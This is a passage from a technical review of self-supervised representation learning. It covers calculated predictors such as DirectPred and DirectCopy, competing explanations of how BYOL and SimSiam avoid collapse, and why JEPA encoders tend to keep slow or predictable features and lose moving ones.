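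| 2 | 80.9% | 88.6% |

The balancing law implies a square root, but the square root was not the best power on either dataset, and all four powers worked. These experiments therefore support using F's eigenvectors more than they support the exact formula for the eigenvalues.

The constant ε has a larger role in the theory. Near the collapsed state, F is close to zero, and if the formula leaves out the division by ‖Fᵏ‖, the predictor is close to εI. The encoder then grows if

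ε − (1 + σ²)ε² − η > 0

This is De Melo Costa and colleagues' escape criterion for a fixed predictor of scale ε. For a weight decay η of 0.1 and a feature that is identical in all views (σ² = 0), it holds when ε is between 0.113 and 0.887. The collapsed state is then unstable, so even a very weak mode grows. A trained predictor doesn't give this protection, because weight decay shrinks it along with the encoder.

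A constant above the range makes every mode collapse, and ε = 1 failed in practice. On STL-10 it gave 31.1%, close to the score of an untrained network. On CIFAR-10 it gave 57.4% after 100 epochs, with large differences between runs, but recovered to 83.2% after 300.

### Weight decay as a threshold

Tian and colleagues' linear model assumes that the random alterations disturb every direction equally, so it can't show which features survive. Wang and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. The alterations leave some directions untouched and add variance σ² to the others. The encoder starts as a multiple δ of the identity matrix, the target is a copy of the encoder, and the predictor is (WWᵀ)ᵏ with no constant.

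Each eigenvalue w of the encoder then evolves separately:

dw/dt = w [ p − (1 + σ²)p² − η ], with p = |w|²ᵏ

The limit on weight decay is the same as in the one-mode equations with τ = 1: above 1/(4(1 + σ²)), a feature decays to zero from any starting size. But σ² now differs between features, so the limit separates them. Training removes a feature if

σ² > 1/(4η) − 1

An untouched feature has σ² = 0, so it can survive any weight decay below ¼, provided it starts large enough. By the theorem, the encoder converges to a multiple of the projection onto the untouched directions, which keeps everything the views have in common and discards the rest, if η is between 1/(4(1 + σ²)) and ¼ and δ²ᵏ is greater than (1 − √(1 − 4η))/2.

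With η = 0.21, for example, the cutoff is σ² = 0.19, so a feature with σ² = 0.25 disappears. Under DirectCopy, an untouched feature settles at w = 0.84 if it starts above 0.55. Under DirectPred, it settles at 0.70 if it starts above 0.30. In this model, DirectCopy therefore produces stronger features but collapses from a wider range of starting values unless its formula includes a constant.

Wang and colleagues also prove that if the labels of a later task depend only on the untouched directions, the number of labelled examples needed grows with the number of those directions rather than with the full input dimension.

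The experiments broadly agree with the theorem. After 300 epochs on STL-10, DirectCopy scored 78.5% with no weight decay, 82.0% with a weight decay of 0.0004, 80.3% with 0.001 and 58.5% with 0.01. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay left F with fewer large eigenvalues.

There is less evidence that the effect is large. Without weight decay, the threshold removes no features, yet accuracy was only 3.5 points below the best. Tian and colleagues used an η of about 0.013 in their STL-10 runs, which puts the cutoff near σ² = 18. Training would therefore discard a feature only if it varied about 18 times as much between views of one image as between images. This is only a rough guide to a real network, but it suggests that ordinary weight decay filters features weakly.

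### Orthogonal predictors

Richemond and colleagues derived calculated predictors in a different way in 2023. They start from the fact that a least-squares predictor's predictions are an orthogonal projection of the targets, then assume that the predictor matrix itself is close to a projection, up to scale. A projection keeps some directions unchanged and removes the others, so its eigenvalues are all 1 or 0.

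That second step doesn't follow from the first. If the alterations disturb two directions unequally, the least-squares predictor might have eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.5, and no rescaling makes each of them 0 or 1. Measurements from a BYOL run on ImageNet with a trained linear predictor are better support. The predictor's rescaled eigenvalues moved toward 0 or 1, and the share near 1 grew during training.

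Any root of a projection is the same projection, so this view allows many formulas for the predictor. Richemond and colleagues calculate roots of F with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. Their Neumann predictor approximates the least-squares formula without inverting a matrix, and their Stiefel predictor approximates the orthogonal matrix nearest to F. All of these predictors use a running average of the calculated matrix.

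The next table gives ImageNet accuracy after 100 epochs, with and without a multiple of the identity added to the predictor. The ratio is the predictor's weak eigenvalue divided by its strong one, before adding this multiple, in the example with eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.04.

| Predictor | Ratio in the example | Without constant | With best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectCopy | 0.05 | 20.9% | 67.5% |
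| Neumann | 0.10 | 61.2% | 68.5% |
| Newton–Schulz (square root) | 0.22 | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| Newton–Schulz twice (fourth root) | 0.47 | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| Stiefel | 0.98 | 66.7% | 68.8% |

A trained linear predictor scored 67.6% in the same setup. After 300 epochs, it scored 71.5%, while the best calculated predictor scored 72.2%. The calculated predictors' leads are small, and Richemond and colleagues picked the best of seven constants for each formula.

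In the column without a constant, the formulas that suppress weak directions most do worst. Adding a constant brings them nearly level with the others. The linear model would predict this if weak modes need a minimum predictor strength to escape collapse.

If the embeddings vary at all in every direction, the orthogonal matrix nearest to F is the identity, and using it as the Stiefel predictor would be the same as having no predictor. The method avoids this by stopping the iteration early. After nine rounds, the weak mode in the example has reached 98% of the strong one, but a mode whose eigenvalue in F is a thousandth of the strongest would have reached only about 4%. More rounds should eventually bring the predictor too close to the identity, but Richemond and colleagues tried no more than nine.

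### Support for the theory, and its limits

The removal experiments showed that a predictor frozen at random weights fails, which suggested that the predictor has to learn. The predictor does have to change as the embeddings change, but calculated predictors show that it can do so without gradient descent, using only F.

The formulas that work all pass strong directions more fully than weak ones. *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism* (2023) describes such predictors as low-pass filters and proves that they can increase the number of dimensions the embeddings use. New filters designed on this principle matched or outperformed existing predictors. Because so many formulas work, it is hard to treat the success of one as evidence for its particular derivation.

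A calculated predictor has the right eigenvectors from the first step, while a trained one has to learn them, so the two may not avoid collapse in the same way. The main experiments on DirectPred, DirectCopy and the orthogonal predictors also kept the moving-average target, so they don't show that a calculated predictor is enough without it.

The evidence that a calculated predictor beats a trained one has also weakened. Tian and colleagues' trained linear predictor scored 69.9% after 300 epochs, but Richemond and colleagues got 71.5% from one with different settings. Part of DirectPred's original lead may therefore have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

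Nonlinear predictors remain largely unexplained. Tian and colleagues guess that a wide hidden layer gives training many starting directions, some of which are well aligned by chance. They also divided the input space into six random regions and estimated a separate correlation matrix for each. This raised DirectPred's accuracy on STL-10 to 78.2%, close to the 78.9% of a two-layer predictor. A second layer may therefore help partly by letting the predictor treat different inputs differently.

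*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) shows the same difference between linear and multilayer predictors in a method whose loss includes an anti-collapse term. A linear predictor trained from random weights converged almost exactly to the least-squares solution. The paper does not predict this for a multilayer predictor, which could absorb a nonlinear distortion of the embeddings without changing the loss.

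### Predictors in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly train their predictors. *SuperJEPA* (2026) uses a two-block transformer to infer the hidden part of a particle jet from the visible part. *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026) trains a predictor to translate between sections of a paper that have different roles. *Learning the Neighborhood* (2025), a paper on molecules, compared a linear predictor, a transformer and no predictor. With no predictor, the loss collapsed to zero. DirectPred's formula suits none of these tasks well, because it assumes two interchangeable views and a predictor that is a single symmetric matrix.

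Theory now influences how some trained predictors are initialized. De Melo Costa and colleagues built ResidualPred, a transformer predictor in which each position initially attends mostly to itself. It improved accuracy and effective rank on tabular data and several image datasets, including ImageNet. However, Richemond and colleagues found that a linear BYOL predictor that started at the identity learned nothing. In ResidualPred, only the attention pattern is made to start near the identity, so the predictor as a whole doesn't have to start as the identity.

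In PEIRA, a method from May 2026, Arbel and colleagues calculate the predictor as a regularised least-squares matrix from running averages and train only the encoder. With a ResNet-50, PEIRA scored 69.2% on ImageNet after 100 epochs, about the same as a published BYOL result of 69.3%. But PEIRA also replaces BYOL's loss with one for which collapse is not a stable outcome. On CIFAR-10, PEIRA kept its accuracy at all three scales of starting weights tested, while a stop-gradient counterpart showed marked dimensional collapse at the smaller scales.

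## Which rival explanations survive?

Since 2022, researchers have proposed at least seven alternatives to Tian and colleagues' explanation of why training avoids collapse. The alternatives start from different measurements, such as the mean of the embeddings or the correlations between their coordinates, but several describe the same mechanism.

### The mean embedding

Zhang and colleagues write each normalised embedding as o + r, where o is the mean embedding of the batch and r is the image's own deviation from it. Every embedding has length 1, so

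‖o‖² + (average of ‖r‖²) = 1

The shared part can grow only if the deviations shrink, and complete collapse leaves nothing but the shared part.

SimSiam's usual target is an embedding, and SimSiam collapses if that target also passes through the predictor. Whatever prevents collapse must therefore lie in the difference between the embedding and the prediction made from it. Zhang and colleagues split this difference into a mean and a deviation and, in effect, compared four targets on CIFAR-100: the prediction alone, the prediction plus the mean, the prediction plus the deviation, and the full embedding.

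| Mean of the target from | Deviations of the target from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Embeddings (ordinary SimSiam) | 66.62% |
| Predictions | Embeddings | 66.15% |
| Embeddings | Predictions | 48.08% |
| Predictions | Predictions | 1% (collapse) |

Either half of the difference prevents collapse on its own, but the deviations provide nearly all of the accuracy.

The mean half pushes embeddings away from their shared direction. In SimSiam, the mean embedding minus the mean prediction contained about −0.5 times the mean prediction. With the stop-gradient on the predictor's side, an arrangement that collapses, the corresponding coefficient was positive. Zhang and colleagues also tried a predictor that only adds one learned vector to every embedding. It prevented collapse and scored 49.82%, close to the score in the third row of the table. The learned vector pointed almost exactly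 along the mean embedding.

*The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* treats growth of the mean representation as the cause of collapse in nearly all self-supervised methods. In its account of SimSiam, a fast predictor almost reproduces the previous step's targets, so the remaining loss measures how far the mean has moved in one step. The mean starts near zero in a randomly initialised network, so it should stay small. But even if each step is small, the mean could still move far over thousands of steps, so this argument could explain a slow collapse better than no collapse.

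In the paper's BYOL runs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a faster-moving target gave a longer mean embedding and lower accuracy. By the identity above, normalised embeddings with a long mean must also have a small spread, so measuring the mean's length detects collapse but doesn't show what caused it. A second experiment is more informative because it intervenes on the mean. On two toy datasets, a matching loss with a penalty on the mean's length did better than SimSiam.

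Controlling the mean does not prevent dimensional collapse, however. *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism* tests a network with no predictor or stop-gradient that subtracts the mean embedding from both branches. Its loss then equals

−(average cosine between views) − variance + 1

A constant encoder scores 0 on this loss, and a perfectly matched, spread-out one scores −1. On CIFAR-10, the network avoided complete collapse, but it was less accurate than SimSiam and used fewer dimensions. This can happen because points spread evenly around one great circle of a sphere have zero mean and the largest possible variance, yet occupy only two dimensions.

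Barlow Twins gave a similar result in the *Common Stability* paper's experiments. The method normally penalises correlations between coordinates. Without that penalty, batch normalisation still removed the mean and the network did not collapse, but its accuracy fell. Removing the mean can therefore prevent complete collapse, but it is not enough to produce a good embedding, and SimSiam can work without this step.

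### Equal spread and decorrelation

Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, explain how training controls the spread of the embeddings in each direction. They analyse a linear encoder with DirectPred's calculated predictor. Let λ_m be the predictor's eigenvalue for mode m, which rises with the mode's spread. If the loss is the squared error, and the noise from the random alterations is left aside, the mode grows at the relative rate

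λ_m(1 − λ_m)

It therefore grows when λ_m is below 1 and shrinks when λ_m is above 1. BYOL and SimSiam use a cosine loss, for which the relative rate is roughly proportional to

λ_m Σ_{k≠m} λ_k(λ_k − λ_m)

Here the modes have no fixed target size. If two modes have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.3, the strong one shrinks and the weak one grows until they are equal.

The equations also predict what happens when a part is missing.

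| Missing part | Squared error | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | All modes shrink to zero | Modes grow without limit |
| Predictor | No learning | Modes slowly become equal |

Simulated linear networks behaved as predicted, but SimSiam did not. It uses a cosine loss, yet it collapsed when Chen and He removed either the predictor or the stop-gradient. The linear model can't collapse to a nonzero constant output because its inputs average zero and its encoder adds no offset, which keeps the mean embedding at zero. The mean-embedding accounts describe complete collapse under a cosine loss, so the two kinds of account are compatible.

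The factor λ_m in front of both formulas slows the growth of weak modes. Halvagal and colleagues designed a family of losses, called IsoLoss, to remove it. For the squared error, one such loss is

L = ½ ‖z₁ − stopgrad(z₂ + z₁ − W_p z₁)‖²

where z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings of the two views. The value is the same as the ordinary squared error, since z₁ cancels, but the gradient with respect to z₁ is now W_p z₁ − z₂. It no longer passes back through the predictor, and the relative growth rate becomes 1 − λ_m. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.1 grows at 0.9 instead of 0.09.

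In Tian and colleagues' theory, the moving average helps because it lets weak modes grow. Halvagal and colleagues therefore expected IsoLoss to work without a moving average and tested the cosine version with a ResNet-18.

| Method | Moving average | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectPred | Yes | 92.0% | 66.6% | 88.8% | 40.1% |
| DirectPred | No | 12.1% | 1.6% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
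| IsoLoss | Yes | 91.5% | 69.0% | 89.0% | 44.8% |
| IsoLoss | No | 91.5% | 64.3% | 87.4% | 40.4% |
| SimSiam | No | 90.7% | 66.3% | 87.5% | 39.8% |

The prediction held on all four datasets, although the moving average still added 1.6 to 4.7 points on three of them. The ResNet-18's eigenvalues also converged as the theory predicts when the predictor was calculated. With BYOL's trained nonlinear predictor, they did so under the cosine loss but stayed widely spread under the squared error.

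One version of IsoLoss turns out to follow an ordinary loss. Suppose the predictor is simply F, the embeddings' correlation matrix, as in DirectCopy without its scaling and constant. The squared-error rule then moves z₁ in the direction z₂ − Fz₁. Gradient descent on

−2 E[z₁ · z₂] + (sum of the squared entries of F)

moves the embeddings in the same direction, provided that F always matches the current encoder and the two views swap roles. For a mode of size s that is identical in both views, this loss equals s² − 2s. It is 0 at collapse and reaches its minimum of −1 at s = 1. In this version, the stop-gradient is just a convenient way to compute the gradient of a loss that collapse does not minimise. The proof that SimSiam's updates follow no loss still stands, because IsoLoss changes those updates.

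If every eigenvalue of F is 1, F is the identity matrix and its off-diagonal entries are zero. For embeddings with zero mean, equal unit spread in every direction therefore implies that no two coordinates are correlated. This connects Halvagal and colleagues' account to Liu, Suganuma and Okatani's. Their paper, *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles*, extends Tian and colleagues' analysis and concludes that the stop-gradient and predictor implicitly decorrelate the coordinates.

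Liu and colleagues measured the correlation matrix of ImageNet image embeddings during training. The matrix approached the identity in BYOL and SimSiam, as it did in Barlow Twins and VICReg, which penalise correlations directly. They then removed the stop-gradient, standardised the embeddings and added the derived constraint to the loss. The results on ImageNet were comparable to those of the original methods.

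The replacement experiment shows that an explicit decorrelation term can replace the stop-gradient. It is weaker evidence that BYOL avoids collapse by decorrelating its embeddings, because decorrelation could also be a by-product of successful training. Zhang and colleagues provide some causal evidence. They trained SimSiam normally, brought it close to collapse by switching to a loss without a predictor, and then trained it on a correlation penalty alone. The deviations from the mean quickly recovered. They attribute the role of the deviations in their four-target experiment to the same effect. If they are right, that experiment is another case of the mechanism that Liu and colleagues describe.

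### A difference in rank between the branches

The rank-difference theory in *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism* also covers methods with no predictor, such as DINO, which subtracts a running mean from its targets and then sharpens them. In BYOL, SimSiam, SwAV and DINO, the targets had a higher effective rank than the online outputs throughout training on CIFAR-10. According to the theory, the online outputs must use more dimensions to match such targets, which raises the rank of the embeddings over time. With a stop-gradient, training can't close the gap by lowering the targets' rank instead.

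A predictor creates the gap by weakening noisy directions. The best linear predictor scales each direction by the fraction of its variance that the two views share. Random alterations tend to add the most noise to directions that are already weak, so the predictor weakens those directions the most.

A fixed formula that strengthens the weak directions of the target might replace the predictor. On CIFAR-100, dividing each direction of the target by its singular value scored 51.1% after 100 epochs, while SimSiam scored 46.1%. By 400 epochs, SimSiam led by 63.4% to 61.9%. On ImageNet, a gentler formula scored 67.7% and SimSiam 68.0%. A trained predictor is therefore unnecessary if something else makes the branches differ in the right way.

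The proof that the gap raises the rank is less convincing. It assumes that each prediction can move directly towards its target, ignoring the encoder and predictor that must produce it. In a linear network, the gap can persist without affecting the encoder. For example, two independent input directions might each have variance 1, with covariances between views of 0.9 and 0.5. If the encoder multiplies them by 1 and 0.5, the best predictor scales the two embedding coordinates by 0.9 and 0.5. The embeddings then have an effective rank of 1.65 and the predictions 1.29, but the encoder doesn't change because the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the inputs.

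In this example, the encoder grows only if the predictor's values are positive but below their optimal values. Weight decay keeps a trained predictor's values in that range. A difference in rank may therefore accompany successful training without being enough to cause it. The poor results that Tian and colleagues got with a near-optimal predictor are consistent with this objection, though regularisation and forced symmetry make those results harder to interpret.

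### How strong features help weak ones

The linear theories leave out competition between neurons that learn at different speeds. Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, study this in a two-layer nonlinear network with two output neurons. Each artificial image contains either a strong or a weak feature, repeated over several patches, with noise in the other patches. Each patch goes into only one of the two views. Batch normalisation of the outputs rules out a constant embedding but allows both neurons to learn the same feature, which would be dimensional collapse.

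The predictor starts as the identity matrix, and only its off-diagonal entries learn. Training then goes through four stages.

1. One neuron, slightly ahead by chance, learns the strong feature.
2. The predictor starts to add this neuron's output to its prediction for the slower neuron. Borrowing the strong feature in this way improves the prediction sooner than learning it again would.
3. The slower neuron learns the weak feature. Batch normalisation divides its prediction by a standard deviation that the borrowed strong feature already dominates. A larger response to the strong feature would increase this divisor and lose much of the gain, while a response to the weak feature increases it far less.
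4. The borrowing fades, and the predictor returns to the identity.

In the third stage, the stop-gradient keeps the slower neuron from learning the borrowed strong feature. Without the stop-gradient, the neuron would also be trained to match predictions that contain that feature, and so would learn it.

Wen and Li prove that, with high probability, training with a predictor leaves the two neurons almost uncorrelated. Without a predictor, both neurons learn the strong feature and their outputs become almost perfectly correlated. The loss comes close to its minimum in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

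They also tested the identity start with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Accuracy was comparable to that with ordinary predictors. The off-diagonal entries rose and then fell on all three datasets, but returned to zero in only some runs. The fixed diagonal and output normalisation may explain why this start worked here but not for Richemond and colleagues.

Wen and Li object that the predictor's alignment with the embeddings at the end of training can't explain its role. The identity matrix aligns with any correlation matrix, yet a predictor fixed at the identity works badly. This is a good argument against inferring the mechanism from the final state, but it doesn't refute the mode equations, which describe how embeddings grow during training.

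The claim that the predictor must become asymmetric is too strong as a general rule. DirectPred nearly matched BYOL on ImageNet with a predictor that is symmetric at every step. Borrowing between neurons is probably just one way to learn weak features, and networks whose predictor is calculated rather than trained, as in DirectPred, probably learn them another way.

### Data that the network cannot fit

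Most of these accounts explain how training avoids collapse. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* also asks what drives collapse in the first place. In its model of free image and label embeddings, the classes stay apart without a predictor or stop-gradient if every image fits one class. If a fraction r of the images fits every class equally well, each label embedding v_i must instead come to rest where

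v_i = (1 − r)v_i + r v̄

with v̄ the average over classes, so the classes merge for any r above zero. The dog and car photographs that shared a crop of grass collapsed for the same reason.

The model also predicts the speed of collapse. At learning rate γ, images move to their labels at a rate of about γ, and the classes merge at a rate of about γr. Accuracy should therefore rise first and fall later, as it did in networks trained without a stop-gradient on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a linear classifier with a controlled share of mislabelled examples, the late decline was also faster when that share was larger, as predicted.

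Ponce and colleagues express the same idea in an equation where prediction error shrinks a linear encoder trained without a stop-gradient. Random crops guarantee some prediction error in image training, so this explanation probably applies there too, although the paper's experiments match images to learned labels, not to other views.

In the minimal model, the classes merge at their mean embedding, which need not grow. Growth in the mean is therefore a result of collapse when embeddings have a fixed length, not the general cause of collapse.

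### The accounts compared

| Account | Main assumptions | What the stop-gradient does | Evidence beyond linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mean and deviation act separately in the gradient | Keeps the predictor's output out of the target, so the difference counters the mean and correlations | Four targets compared on CIFAR-100 |
| Halvagal and colleagues | Linear encoder, Gaussian inputs, calculated predictor | Makes weak modes grow | IsoLoss with a ResNet-18 on four datasets |
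| Wen and Li | Two features, two neurons, normalised outputs | Keeps the slower neuron from learning borrowed features | Proof for a nonlinear network; predictor measurements on three datasets |
| Liu and colleagues | Similar to Tian and colleagues' linear model | Implicitly decorrelates coordinates | An explicit constraint replaces it on ImageNet |
| *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism* | Shared eigenvectors, freely moving outputs | Prevents the target's rank from falling to match the prediction's | Rank measurements in four methods; fixed filters up to ImageNet |
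| *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* | Mean starts near zero, fast predictor or slow target | Helps to limit growth of the mean | Toy data and ImageNet-100 |
| *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* | Free embeddings, some images fit every class | Permits resting points with separate classes | Small network on MNIST |

The decorrelation account has the broadest support, since three groups reached it by different routes and tested it by changing the loss or the target. The clearest remaining disagreement is about whether the predictor is still needed after the encoder has learned its features. In Wen and Li's model, the predictor becomes the identity by the end of training, so replacing it with the identity late in training should do no harm. Linear theories with a squared error predict that the same replacement would cause directions disturbed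 by alterations to the input to start shrinking.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar switch when they brought SimSiam close to collapse, but after only five epochs and without Wen and Li's output normalisation. A decisive experiment would make the switch late, with and without that normalisation, and track effective rank as well as accuracy, because batch normalisation doesn't rule out dimensional collapse.

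Researchers could test the equal-spread explanation against the borrowing one by adding a faint artificial feature to the images and comparing three predictors: an ordinary trained one, one forced to stay symmetric, and the one IsoLoss calculates. If asymmetry is essential, only the ordinary predictor should lead the encoder to learn the faint feature. IsoLoss should also succeed if faster growth of weak modes is enough. Existing accuracy scores can't settle this, because a network can classify most images correctly without learning every weak feature.

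The rank-difference account needs a simpler check. Researchers could solve for the best predictor at every step, without the symmetry imposed in Tian and colleagues' runs, and record the effective rank of both branches. If the ranks still differ but the encoder's rank does not change, a rank difference alone does not prevent dimensional collapse.

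## Which features does training keep, and which does it lose?

A network can give different images different outputs and still discard information someone needs. Methods that predict embeddings tend to keep the features of one view that can be predicted from the other and lose the rest. This helps when the rest is noise, but an encoder can also keep the background of a video and lose the object moving in front of it.

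### Predicting embeddings and reconstructing inputs

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, compare two ways of training an encoder. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the embedding of a target view, and they count BYOL and SimSiam as JEPAs. A masked autoencoder reconstructs the target view itself, such as the hidden pixels of a photograph. Its target is fixed data, so a constant embedding doesn't minimise its loss.

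The encoder is a stack of n matrices with no nonlinearity between them, followed by a single matrix as the predictor or decoder. The stack can compute only what one matrix could, but it learns differently because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the strength of all the other layers. The analysis rests on three assumptions.

1. Each feature is uncorrelated with every other feature, both within a view and between views, and correlates positively with itself between views.
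2. All the matrices start at the same small scale and already line up with the features.
3. Training uses very small steps, no weight decay and, for the JEPA, a stop-gradient on the target.

As in the two-weight model, a is a feature's variance, c is its covariance between views, and the best predictor weight is c/a, known as the regression coefficient. If w is the encoder's overall weight on the feature, then

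JEPA: dw/dt = c·w^(3 − 1/n) − a·w³

Reconstruction: dw/dt = c·w^(2 − 1/n) − a·w³

The equations differ only in one exponent, but they lead to different final weights:

JEPA: w = (c/a)ⁿ

Reconstruction: w = (c/a)^(n/(n+1))

These weights follow from a balancing law like Tian and colleagues'. The predictor and the n encoder layers start equally strong on each feature, and training keeps them equal. In a JEPA, the encoder scales the input and the target alike, so the predictor alone has to supply the factor c/a. Each encoder layer therefore also settles at c/a, and the n layers multiply to (c/a)ⁿ. In reconstruction, the encoder doesn't scale the target, so the n + 1 matrices of the encoder and decoder together multiply to c/a.

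### Two features

Suppose a noisy feature has variance 4 and covariance 1, so its coefficient is 0.25. Suppose also that a clean feature has variance 1 and covariance 0.9, so its coefficient is 0.9. The encoder ends with the following weights on the two features.

| Encoder layers | JEPA, noisy | JEPA, clean | Reconstruction, noisy | Reconstruction, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
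| 3 | 0.016 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

With three layers, the JEPA's weight on the clean feature is 47 times its weight on the noisy one. For reconstruction, the ratio is 2.6. The reconstruction ratio never exceeds 3.6, the JEPA's ratio with one layer, however many layers the encoder has.

Noise that differs between views raises a feature's variance without raising its covariance, so the coefficient falls. In a JEPA, the lower coefficient suppresses the feature once per layer. This suppression is gradual and happens without weight decay, whereas Wang and colleagues' weight-decay threshold removes noisy features outright.

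Reconstruction and the JEPA can also learn the features in different orders. With three layers and a starting weight of 0.001, the equations show that reconstruction learns the noisy feature first, because it has the higher covariance. The noisy feature reaches half its final weight in 0.89 times the time the clean one takes. In the JEPA, it takes 1.5 times as long as the clean one. With five layers, the same starting weight is already slightly above the noisy feature's final weight in the JEPA, so the JEPA never strengthens that feature.

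This order is less robust than the final weights. In Littwin and colleagues' formula for the JEPA's learning time, the largest term depends on covariance, and the regression coefficient appears only in smaller terms. All the terms grow as the starting weight shrinks, but the largest grows fastest, so the coefficient has less influence on the order. If the three-layer encoder's starting weight is below about 0.00002, the JEPA also learns the noisy feature first.

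The coefficient also affects whether a feature escapes collapse. By De Melo Costa and colleagues' criterion for training without weight decay, a feature grows from near zero only if c/a exceeds the predictor's scale. With a predictor fixed at 0.5, the clean feature would escape and the noisy one would not.

### Simulations of the linear model

Littwin and colleagues trained deep linear networks from ordinary random weights, which breaks their second assumption. They used data in which the features with higher covariance had lower regression coefficients. Reconstruction learned the features in order of covariance, and the JEPA learned them in the reverse order, so with limited training time the two methods could learn quite different features from the same data. When covariance and coefficient rose together, both methods learned them in the same order.

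In numerical solutions of the equations for features with equal covariance but different coefficients, reconstruction learned the features at about the same time. The JEPA learned them one after another, with longer gaps for deeper encoders.

For video, they model each frame as a sum of patterns whose brightness varies over time, plus noise. The coefficient between consecutive frames is then

c/a = γ × (pattern variance) / (pattern variance + noise variance)

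where γ is the correlation of a pattern's brightness from one frame to the next. A noiseless pattern that never changes has a coefficient of 1, so it keeps its full weight at any depth. A noiseless pattern with γ = 0.9 drops to 0.59 in a five-layer encoder. The mechanism that filters out noise thus also favours whatever stays still.

### A fixed background and a moving dot

Two years earlier, Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, had found this failure in an experiment. Their videos showed one dot moving inside a square for 17 frames, and the predictor received the dot's displacement at each step. The background was either random noise or photographs. It either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos.

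JEPAs were trained with either SimCLR's contrastive loss or VICReg, which adds penalties for low variance and for correlated coordinates to the prediction error. The test was whether a linear layer could recover the dot's position from the embeddings.

The JEPAs located the dot well when the background changed, and unlike reconstruction, they didn't need retuning as the noise got brighter. They failed when the background was fixed, even though Sobal and colleagues tuned every method separately for each type and level of noise. Reconstruction handled both kinds of background up to fairly high brightness. Replacing the background with a single motionless dot harmed the JEPAs similarly.

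### Does the failure come from the loss or from the dynamics?

An encoder can minimise the loss without encoding anything about the dot. Suppose it copies the background noise into the embedding and the predictor leaves its input unchanged. The next frame has the same background, so the prediction error is zero. Backgrounds differ between videos and their pixels are independent, so VICReg's two penalties are also zero. The total loss is therefore zero, its lowest possible value. Sobal and colleagues show that the same encoder also minimises SimCLR's loss in the limit of infinitely many negative pairs. Preventing collapse with penalties or negatives therefore doesn't ensure that the embedding keeps information about the dot.

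But the argument doesn't show that training has to lose the dot. The predictor can account for the dot's motion, so an encoder that recorded the dot's position could also allow accurate predictions. When several encoders have a low loss, the training dynamics determine which one is learned, and a background that can be copied straight from the pixels is probably easier to learn than the dot's position.

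BYOL and SimSiam are different because a constant embedding minimises their loss, so the minimum can't favour one feature over another. In Littwin and colleagues' model, the preference comes entirely from how the weights grow under a stop-gradient. The same bias can therefore come from either the minimum of the loss or the way the weights grow during training.

### Nonlinear tests in 2026

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) separated predictability from usefulness. Small images showed a predictable moving background and a corner patch that was either on or off. The patch determined which action earned a reward, but a new coin flip set it at every step.

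A linear classifier could read the patch from the JEPA's embeddings only 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With reconstruction, it was right every time. The JEPA had not collapsed, since its embeddings had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions in use) of about 40. Enlarging the embedding from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised the score only to 56%, so a shortage of dimensions didn't explain the failure either. In a second environment, Pendharkar made the patch increasingly likely to keep its value, and the JEPA began to record it. The patch still determined the reward, so the difference came from its predictability. Training on reward labels for 2% of the steps raised the score to 77%.

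*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested transformer networks on simple video games. Its baseline was LeWorldModel, a JEPA with an anti-collapse term that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. The table gives the error of a nonlinear probe trained to recover parts of the game Pong from the embeddings, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

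| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| LeWorldModel with stop-gradient, tuned | 0.103 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The probe could locate the ball from an untrained network's embeddings, so training with the default settings removed that information. Tuning the settings recovered most of it in Pong but not in a harder golf game, where the tuned LeWorldModel still lost both kinds of moving obstacle but kept the wooden background. Adding a stop-gradient didn't recover the obstacles either, which supports the view that the bias doesn't depend on the stop-gradient.

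The embedding had 192 dimensions and each game could be described with eight numbers or fewer, so the encoder had room for all of them. The games were also deterministic, and the predictor received past embeddings and the actions, so a good enough predictor could have predicted much of the ball's path. But the ball lacked persistence from frame to frame, a property closer to what a linear regression coefficient measures than to predictability in general.

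Losing moving features hurt control. On four tasks with a fixed wooden background, plans made with LeWorldModel succeeded 20% of the time. Plans made with MotionJEPA, which is also trained to predict an embedding of the difference between consecutive frames, succeeded 82% of the time.

Training an encoder to infer the agent's action from two frames is another way to preserve movement, but it favors what the agent controls. In Pong, such an encoder kept the bats, which the actions controlled, and lost the ball and the score. Sobal and colleagues saw the same limitation when they added dots that the agent didn't control.

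### Unpredictable features that predict others

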